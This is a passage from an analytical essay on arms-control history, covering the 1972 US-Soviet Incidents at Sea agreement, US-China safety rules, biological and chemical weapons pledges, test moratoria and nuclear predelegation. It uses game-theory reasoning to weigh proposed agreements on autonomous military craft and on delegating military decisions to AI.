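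The US Navy wanted safer encounters but no limits on where it could sail or what it could do there. From 1986 the Soviet government proposed much wider naval limits, such as areas closed to anti-submarine forces. Lacy (1991) points out in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* that American officials rejected nearly all of these proposals, although they had proposed the 1972 agreement themselves.

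### Whether the agreement made the difference

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to figures that Pedrozo takes from Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. These totals probably include many minor events, because a history by David Winkler, which Bogart reviews in *Incidents at Sea*, lists only about 250 adversarial encounters before the agreement, or about nine a year since 1945. Those who have studied the record still agree that incidents declined. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

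Better relations could also explain the fall in incidents, since Nixon's Moscow summit produced nearly a dozen agreements. Incidents had dropped earlier without any rules, from late 1968 through 1969, after the United States complained about them. That lull ended in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet ships took part in a worldwide exercise.

Evidence from times of bad relations is more useful. In October 1973 the superpowers sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war, and no serious incident occurred between them. Relations worsened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. According to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, the yearly naval meetings became the only direct contact between the two militaries, and crews still behaved professionally "with small exceptions".

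Breaches of the agreement show how the system worked. In April 1980, while the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, American officials counted six breaches by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days. The US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review existed to deal with such breaches, and that a delay might let the Soviets claim the United States had broken the agreement. The American delegation went to Moscow and raised the complaints but declined the more lavish entertainment. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, adds that the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

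The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreck. The US Navy protested through the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley recalled that he told the Soviet side to "cut it out" and that they did. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that Soviet officers were conciliatory at the next review.

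These cases are stronger evidence than the yearly totals because particular kinds of harassment stopped after a complaint, even as relations were getting worse. But nearly all the evidence is American. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, objects that Winkler interviewed almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources. It is therefore hard to know whether Soviet officers changed their behavior because of the rules or because of a fear of war that would have restrained them anyway.

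The agreement covered only the high seas, so it gave no guidance on confrontations in territorial waters. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters peacefully. Soviet warships rammed both. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. The American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that his government back off. In September 1989 the Soviet government acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States acknowledged that it no longer needed to demonstrate the right so provocatively.

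### Why the rules lasted

Each crew could see what the other was doing. A captain who aimed a gun at a ship a few hundred metres away could hardly deny it, so the chance of detection, q in the repeated game, was close to 1. Cheating also gained little, so T was barely above R. Blocking a rival's path might disrupt an afternoon of flight operations, and the rival could do the same the next day. Both sides also expected to keep meeting at sea for decades.

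Each navy also gained something it valued. The agreement gave the Soviet navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which no other Soviet service had, and this raised its standing at home. The US Navy could fly more safely around its carriers and gave up little freedom to operate. The rules were modest and clear, which seems to help agreements last. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in missile launch notification, where simple agreements between two states have lasted and broad, intrusive systems have often failed.

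Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told his delegation not to brag, posture or try to learn secrets. At the reviews, officers discussed incidents in private, using documents stamped for American and Soviet eyes only, according to Winkler in a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In the mid-1980s a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which would have been much harder to say in front of reporters. After a complaint, the Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

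### The weaker record with China

The United States and China have tried to copy this system in stages. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. In 2014 they added rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming weapons, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft.

| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Navy leaders acting for their heads of government | Defence ministries |
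| Rules | Detailed from the start | Vague in 1998, more detailed from 2014, not binding |
| Complaints | Private | Often public, including on social media |
| Talks during crises | Continued, with one six-month delay in 1985 | China has repeatedly broken off military contacts, usually over Taiwan |

The 2015 air rules have a particularly large loophole, because pilots need to follow them only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) reports. Because missions sometimes involve harassment, the exception can excuse it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The U.S.-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* (2016) concludes that the rules create no new obligations.

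Dangerous encounters continued under these arrangements. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, and two of them tried to snag the cable it was towing. In 2023 a Chinese fighter flew close to an American B-52 bomber.

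Redden and Saunders argue that the existing rules were good enough to prevent the incidents at sea, but that China sometimes chose not to follow them. China regards American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and hostile, and harasses the ships and planes to make the surveillance riskier. A rule that removed the danger would therefore also remove China's leverage. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but that "we care about national security more".

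Near its own coast, then, China seems to gain more from harassment than from mutual restraint, so T is above R. Its navy has behaved differently far from home. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese and American crews were cooperative and professional during anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden.

According to Pedrozo, most Chinese interference between 2005 and 2009 came from fisheries and ocean-survey agencies, which an agreement between navies would not bind. He also opposed a 1972-style agreement because it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige. Prestige was one reason the Soviet navy wanted to keep its agreement with the United States.

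China's interests may be changing as its forces operate more widely. Doshi (2020) argued that the two countries had equivalent interests in managing crises outside Asia, and that China had less reason to fear that contact would expose weakness. Redden and Saunders suggested in 2012 that such a change might take 10 to 15 years. The reports from 2023 indicate the opposite in the western Pacific, where Admiral Samuel Paparo said he believed Chinese forces had been "directed to be more aggressive".

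Rules that fail to prevent a clash can still limit it. Agreements on the disputed border between India and China did not stop the fighting there in 2020, but CNAS notes that both armies generally avoided using firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. CNAS thinks this norm probably reduced the death toll.

### Rules for craft without crews

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement. Their argument relies on outsiders being able to see where an uncrewed vessel goes and whether it fires.

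Their proposal, and others they list beside it, include:

- **Rules of the road** for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet.
- **Marking**, by paint, lights or radio broadcasts, to show how autonomous a craft is.
- **Off-limits areas**, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route.
- **Notice and a hotline**, so that a government can announce a deployment in a disputed area and answer questions about an incident.
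- **A shoot-second posture**, under which autonomous craft fire only if someone fires at them.

A government could adopt the last of these on its own by announcing that its autonomous ships will return fire but never fire first. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the best rules are those a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to keep fighting.

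They also describe the failure of rules that European navies had followed for centuries on how to stop and seize merchant ships in wartime. A submarine in the First World War could follow those rules only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that forced drones to give up their main advantage in combat would probably collapse in the same way, so rules of conduct suit peacetime and crises better than war.

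The idea has found some interest in China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in its army, wrote in 2020 in favour of confidence-building measures between the two militaries, including on AI, and cited the 1972 agreement. Lauren Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023) revived the proposal under the name Autonomous Incidents Agreement, with more emphasis on what happens after an accident. It called for an agreed procedure that would offer governments a way out of unwanted conflict. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 might carry messages after an accident, but it has no published rules of conduct.

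Existing law leaves gaps that an agreement would have to fill. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and they call for a captain to depart from the rules when circumstances demand it. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, report that the United States, Britain and three close allies treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations, but that there is no settled international definition. A remote operator might count as the lookout. If there is no operator, it is unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

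### Two uncrewed boats meet

Suppose two armed patrol boats from rival navies, with nobody aboard or steering them, approach head-on. Each travels at 10 metres a second (about 20 knots), and they detect each other 5 kilometres apart. Their owners have programmed them separately:

- Boat A approaches unknown vessels to within 500 metres to identify them, and fires at any vessel that aims a weapon at it.
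- Boat B aims its gun at anything that comes within 1,000 metres.

The gap between boats A and B closes at 20 metres a second, and for 200 seconds nothing looks wrong. When they are 1,000 metres apart, B aims its gun and A opens fire. Both programs have worked as designed, and an officer watching from shore would have had no time to intervene.

Now suppose the two navies have agreed on some rules. Each boat broadcasts its nationality and that it has no crew. Boats stay at least 2,000 metres apart, and turn right if they meet head-on. They don't aim weapons at each other, and they fire only if fired upon. Each navy keeps an officer on a hotline.

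A no longer needs to come close to identify B. The boats have 150 seconds before they reach the 2,000-metre limit, and both turn right and pass. If a fault keeps A on its old course, B can turn away at the same speed, so A never catches up. Meanwhile, B's navy calls the hotline, and A's navy can take control of its boat or explain the fault. If A fires anyway, B's navy may lose the boat but no sailors, so it risks less by waiting for the first shot than it would with a crewed ship.

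The distance rule revives the question of whether to set a specific distance, which the negotiators left open in 1972. An experienced captain can judge what "well clear" means, but a programmer has to turn it into a number. A number also makes breaches easier to establish. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots. American officers called it unsafe, but the 1972 text sets no minimum distance. Moss thinks it may be time to set one, since radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure.

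Two boats can still measure the same distance differently. If each boat's radar can be off by 10% in either direction, A may read 2,200 metres when the true distance is 2,000, while B reads 1,800 and reports a breach. To be sure that B never reads less than 2,000, A has to stay about 2,220 metres away, which means keeping its own radar reading above roughly 2,440. The navies could agree on that margin in advance, or leave small differences for the yearly review.

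Predictable uncrewed boats are also easy to exploit. If a rival knows that a boat always turns away at 2,000 metres, it can send fishing vessels to herd the boat out of a strait without firing a shot. China has used civilian vessels against crewed American ships, so the agreement would have to cover civilian vessels too. Otherwise a navy might secretly program its boats to hold their course.

### What these rules leave out

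The boats' tracks would look the same if sailors had steered them by radio. This makes the rules easier to check than a promise of human approval, but it also means they do not restrict delegation. A navy could keep all five rules while letting software make every decision in the encounter, including whether to return fire, but it might still be breaking the Shenzhen understanding that people will be involved in major military actions.

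Marking is the only measure on the list that would reveal how much a navy had delegated, and it is the hardest to trust. A navy can mark a boat as remotely controlled and then switch it to act alone. It might have a reason to lie, since a rival could act more boldly toward a boat it knew no one was watching. Horowitz and Scharre add that terms such as "levels of autonomy" are murky, and that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems.

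Rules of conduct could encourage delegation. If they cut the loss from accidents in the stag hunt from 2 to 1.25, a state would need to be 80% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back, up from 50%. Fewer accidents would be a gain, especially if both sides were going to delegate anyway, but they would weaken one reason to pledge not to delegate.

Off-limits areas come closest to a limit on delegation that a rival could check. But a workable ban would have to exclude every uncrewed craft, including those that people steer remotely. Navies would lose useful surveillance, and a government might fear that staying out would weaken its claim to the waters. Horowitz and Scharre expect agreement to be hardest where an accident is most likely to escalate, because ownership of those areas is disputed.

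## The renunciation of biological weapons and other promises of non-use

The rules at sea lasted partly because each navy gave up little by following them and a captain could see a breach from the bridge. Governments give up more when they promise not to use or own a weapon, and rivals often can't see whether they are keeping the promise. In both respects, these promises are closer to a pledge not to delegate decisions to AI. Governments made several such promises about weapons in the twentieth century, with very different results.

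### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found no sign that American officials had discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand.

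The United States renounced biological weapons mainly because they weren't much use. Nixon's science advisers reported that germs acted slowly and unpredictably and deteriorated in storage. The army had run extensive tests and believed it could carry out a large-scale attack, but the country already had nuclear weapons, which were a far more reliable threat. The National Security Council judged the military value of retaliating with germs "not great". The United States kept its chemical weapons, which it considered a useful deterrent.

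Biological weapons were also cheap to produce, which was a drawback for a superpower because weaker countries could acquire them too. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some chemical or biological capability. The United States therefore stood to gain if other governments also gave up germ weapons. At home, the arms race was straining the budget, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's memoirs don't mention the decision. Bidgood and Revill, following Jonathan Tucker's 2002 history of it, judge that he treated the question as a military and political one, not a moral one.

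In the payoff table, T was below R for Nixon's government. S was probably above P, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons and gained little from having biological weapons of its own. If so, holding back was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did. A government with the same preferences about letting software order a nuclear launch will keep its promise not to do so even if its rival doesn't. But that promise doesn't show how the government will treat forms of delegation it finds useful, just as giving up biological weapons didn't lead Nixon to give up gas.

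### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty that would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet government opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but it has no inspectors. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site checks from the British draft. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

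The Soviet leadership had decided to cheat before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a large expansion at the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then new, to look for microbes that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. At least seven or eight plants could start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls it by far the largest such programme any country has undertaken.

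American openness did little to reassure the Soviet military. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, converted its laboratories and invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of them. A senior Russian academic later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the United States did to back them up.

The United States had also given Moscow reason to doubt its renunciation. The FBI and the US Army had fed the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was continuing a secret programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision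 to violate the treaty. It may still have made the violation larger. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), he and Zilinskas think that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but a failed search can't prove that no programme exists. A government that requires human approval for its strikes would have the same difficulty convincing a suspicious rival that it does.

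### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States disputed this in 1980, but no outsider had the right to inspect the laboratory, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible for years. One of them, the American biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in the early 1990s. The team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

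Proof of the wider programme came from people who worked in it. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it but left the officials who ran it in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, then drew out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. Three laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Western governments did gain access to many of the civilian plants, because they were paying to convert them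 to other work.

The first defector came more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. One case can't establish a rate, but a detection chance of about 7% a year would produce an average wait that long. In the repeated game, 6% was enough to deter cheating when T was 4 and δ was 0.9. But that result assumes the rival retaliates. The United States had given up biological weapons because it didn't want them, and it had no more use for them in 1990 than in 1969. The Soviet Union therefore lost almost nothing when it was caught, and a better chance of detection would not have changed that. The discovery also didn't stop Bush and Gorbachev from signing START, a major nuclear arms treaty, in July 1991.

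A state is most likely to keep a promise when it has no use for what it gives up, as Nixon's government had no use for biological weapons. But such a state is also unlikely to retaliate in kind if its rival cheats. Both points would apply to a pledge not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. With drones, each side would like to delegate to software anyway, which makes its threat to delegate in return more believable but also makes it more tempted to cheat.

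The Soviet case also shows that a leader's promise may not bind the institutions below. Leitenberg says a small group of scientists, officers and defence officials kept the programme going, and that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. The weapons had limited value to the state, since no Soviet delivery system for germs could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The payoff from cheating (T) may have been high for those officials even if it was low for the country. Similarly, commanders who valued fast weapons could quietly drop human approvals that their president had promised to keep.

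A state that let AI make decisions its drone operators used to approve could not easily hide the change from those operators. A drone unit is much smaller than a network of biological weapons laboratories, so fewer people could reveal the secret, but a defector from the unit could tell a rival about a change that satellites cannot detect.

### Poison gas

The ban on poison gas was a clear example of a conditional pledge. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas and germs in war but not their production. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined with reservations, under which the protocol bound them only toward other members and stopped binding them toward an enemy that used gas first or whose allies did. In effect, they promised not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so they could retaliate. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

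In June 1942 Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it went on using gas in China (Roosevelt, *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, 1942). The following April, after Churchill had made a statement about possible German use of gas, Roosevelt saw no point in adding to it (Dunn, *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, 1943). He changed his mind within six weeks. On 8 June 1943 he said there was growing evidence that the Axis powers were preparing to use gas, and he promised immediate retaliation against munitions centres, seaports and other military targets throughout the territory of any that did (Wairarapa Times-Age, *Gas Warfare*, 1943). He also said that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. Berlin radio denied the charge about Axis preparations and accused the "Anglo-Saxons" of looking for an alibi to use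 banned weapons themselves (Evening Post, *German Repudiation*, 1943).

Roosevelt's statement named the forbidden act and how the United States would respond. The next day the US Chemical Warfare Service announced that it was ready to match the enemy. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, names no forbidden act or response and includes no declaration of readiness.

Germany and the Western Allies never used gas against each other in battle during the war. Historians disagree about why.

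The wording of the pledges suggests that **fear of retaliation** explains the restraint. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it against China, when neither victim could retaliate in kind. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but by most accounts an expert told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. If so, a false belief about the Allies' weapons helped to deter him.

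Unreadiness explains some of the early restraint. In 1940, for example, British officials doubted whether Britain could or would retaliate if Italy used gas. Unreadiness explains much less of the restraint in later years, when both sides had large stocks.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, favors military culture as the explanation for the restraint on gas. He points out that gas should have been hard to restrain, because it worked best in a surprise attack. General Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, thought an attacker had the advantage even against an equally prepared defender. But neither side's armed forces liked gas. British army officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the Royal Air Force preferred to fill its bombers with explosives and incendiaries. German commanders planned fast offensives, and gas would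 have slowed them and clogged their supply lines.

Legro's best evidence is how governments treated incidents that could have ended the restraint.

| Incident | Response |
|---|---|
| September 1939: Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge, killing and injuring several Germans | The German military assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and did not reply in kind |
| Late 1940: Britain received reports that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia | The War Office rejected a proposal to threaten Italy and ordered that any use receive no publicity |
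| 1942: Strong evidence showed that Japan was using gas in China | The British army thought it best to ignore this, fearing gas attacks on India |
| December 1943: A German raid on Bari harbour in Italy released mustard gas from an American supply ship | The Allies imposed censorship, then prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first |

The response to Japan seems to support the view that fear of retaliation kept states from using gas. Legro answers that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. But by June 1944 Allied troops were crowded into Normandy, where German gas could have done great harm, so fear of retaliation may still have been a reason. The explanations are also hard to separate because they affect different payoffs but, with gas, both favored restraint. An army that dislikes a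 weapon sees less to gain from using it, which lowers T, while a credible threat of retaliation raises the expected harm from going first.

These governments could also choose how to interpret an attack. Victims could recognize gas but could not tell whether the enemy's leaders had ordered its use, so a government that wanted to preserve restraint could treat it as a mistake. Rivals who pledged not to delegate decisions to AI would face similar doubts much more often, because software could have made the decision in nearly any drone strike. By Legro's reasoning, the outcome would depend partly on what the armed forces wanted. An army that had built its plans around fast autonomous attack would be quick to see a breach, and Hegseth's instruction that "speed wins" encourages such plans.

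### Submarines and cities

Limits on submarines collapsed within weeks of the start of the Second World War. Under rules the major powers reaffirmed in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without providing for the safety of those on board. Hitler ordered his captains to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. The captain, Joseph Lemp, claimed that the ship had been zigzagging and had no lights on, but neither claim was true.

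Legro traces the mistake to training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, had taught his crews to attack and never miss an opportunity. They did not receive instructions on how to follow the rules until the eve of war. British submarine crews had trained mainly to gather intelligence and attack warships. In December the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German plane chased the submarine off.

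Britain believed that Germany had sunk the Athenia deliberately and took defensive measures. German submariners cited those measures to demand freedom to attack, and by October Germany had largely dropped the restrictions on attacking British shipping. Britain followed the next spring.

Germany also had more to gain from breaking the rules, because Britain depended on imports by sea. Legro doubts that geography explains the difference, since the British navy long expected to fight Japan, another island power, and still neglected submarines. But the American navy also neglected submarines, and it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Culture may explain who broke the rules by accident better than it explains who kept them when there was much to gain from breaking them.

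Hitler's late order did not keep a submarine force built to attack from sinking the Athenia. A rule added to software just before deployment may work as badly if engineers have trained the software to find and hit as many targets as possible.

Britain and Germany had no treaty on air attacks, but at the start of the Second World War they agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities. Legro shows that this restraint was weakening before the accidental raid on London. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and the British government approved a bombing offensive four days later. Germany did not retaliate with similar raids, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had lost his head.

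The accidental raid on London on 24 August involved only 12 aircraft and killed four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers toward Berlin the next day. He had been discussing a raid on Berlin since July and had given 1 September as a planning date. The Royal Air Force had believed in bombing an enemy's homeland since the First World War, while the German air force was organised mainly to support armies. Britain also had few other ways to strike Germany after the fall of France. Legro admits that Churchill's motives remain controversial, but the London raid probably gave him a reason to do what he already wanted.

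Both sides could see these breaches, so detection was not the problem. The rules were worth much more to one side than to the other, and the stronger temptation decided the outcome. Rival states may differ just as widely in what they would gain from delegating. A state short of trained drone pilots, for example, would have a higher T than one with plenty. The wider laws of war have a similar record. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states have generally kept the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed.

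### The nuclear test moratorium

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty, and each was free to start again. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet government said it would not test unless a Western power did. France, which had not joined the moratorium, carried out its first test in February 1960.

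The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

An explosion in the atmosphere was almost certain to be detected, but the Americans had missed the preparations, which must have taken months. The Soviet government gained a head start because it was ready to test on a large scale and the United States was not. A pledge not to delegate decisions to AI could end the same way if one side kept its software and crews in practice while the other let theirs decline.

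The episode also made later promises less believable. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many of Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months when the Soviet Union carried out none.

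Reagan also argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so a joint halt would stop the Americans from catching up. Chinese leaders would see an American proposal to freeze military AI while the United States was ahead in much the same way. Bidgood and Revill still think Gorbachev's gesture helped, because it revived talks on testing, which led to joint verification experiments in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990.

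### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union followed, but he invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev replied on 5 October that the Soviet Union would, among other steps, eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and nuclear warheads for short-range missiles. Bush and Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

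Bush acted because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. A negotiated treaty would have taken too long, and he also wanted to save money. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and the Gulf War had shown how effective precise conventional weapons could be. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Both countries had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces. T had therefore fallen for both sides, and holding back was probably Bush's best choice whatever Gorbachev did.

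Bush also took more care in presenting his offer than Gorbachev had in 1985. Gorbachev had sent Reagan a private letter and announced his moratorium publicly the next day, and American officials took the quick announcement as a sign of propaganda. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before speaking on television. Many senior Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine, but Gorbachev accepted it.

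Both governments carried out most of what they had promised, withdrawing thousands of weapons. By the middle of 1992 Russia had brought home the short-range weapons based in other former Soviet republics. Nobody verified the cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping every promise. The United States could tolerate the uncertainty because a few hundred extra Russian warheads would have done little to change the balance, so its payoff if it kept its promises and Russia cheated (S) was close to its payoff if both kept them (R).

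Bush knew that Gorbachev was deceiving him about biological weapons when he invited him to give up another kind of weapon, so trust can't explain the agreement. He made the offer two months after the last recorded complaint about the Soviet biological programme. The United States and China could likewise exchange lists of decisions they reserve for people without first settling their other disputes. Each government would write its own list, so the two would not need similar forces.

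Such lists would be weaker evidence of restraint than the withdrawals were, because a navy needs time to put nuclear weapons back on its ships but can restore an automatic mode with a switch. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse. They also think restraint is easier once weapons programmes have levelled off, but military AI in the United States and China is still growing quickly.

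## How the Cold War rivals limited delegation of nuclear launch

The United States and the Soviet Union both gave officers some authority to launch nuclear weapons if their leaders were dead or out of reach, and Soviet engineers designed a system that would have launched them without any human involvement. Yet neither government delegated as much as it could have, even though no agreement limited delegation and each knew little about the other's arrangements.

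### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one aim usually harms the other. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from launching also stops a loyal officer who hasn't received the code.

Planners tried to measure both how reliably forces would launch when ordered and how unlikely an unauthorised launch was. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to launch. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms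 and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

Under the two-person rule, American missile officers worked in pairs, and both had to turn their keys at the same moment. This made an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also made a valid order less likely to be carried out. As an invented example, suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without authority and a 5% chance of failing to act on a valid order. If the two behave independently, requiring both cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in a million and the chance that a valid order is carried out from 95% to about 90%.

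### What pushed towards delegation

Leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack. An American president would have at most 12, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the Soviet timetable in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it with about 14 minutes left. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide after radar confirmation, they would have had less than three minutes to spare.

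A strike on Moscow from closer range could have left no time to respond. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined the interview, said that the Pershing II missiles the United States put in West Germany from 1983 could only have been meant to kill the Soviet leadership, because they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles. American officials said the Pershing IIs couldn't reach Moscow either. Kataev's department considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

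A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a nuclear attack can either launch as soon as it detects the attack coming or arrange in advance for other people or a machine to decide.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower delegated decisions on using nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s he allowed their use for air defence over US territory. He authorised broader instructions in May 1957 and approved them in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These instructions covered the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others.

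Eisenhower's instructions let a commander use nuclear weapons if the enemy attacked US territory or major American forces and nobody could reach the president in time. The authority lapsed once contact was possible again. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this power "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving a local commander this power "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

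The instructions still carried a large risk because they mostly didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking the president.

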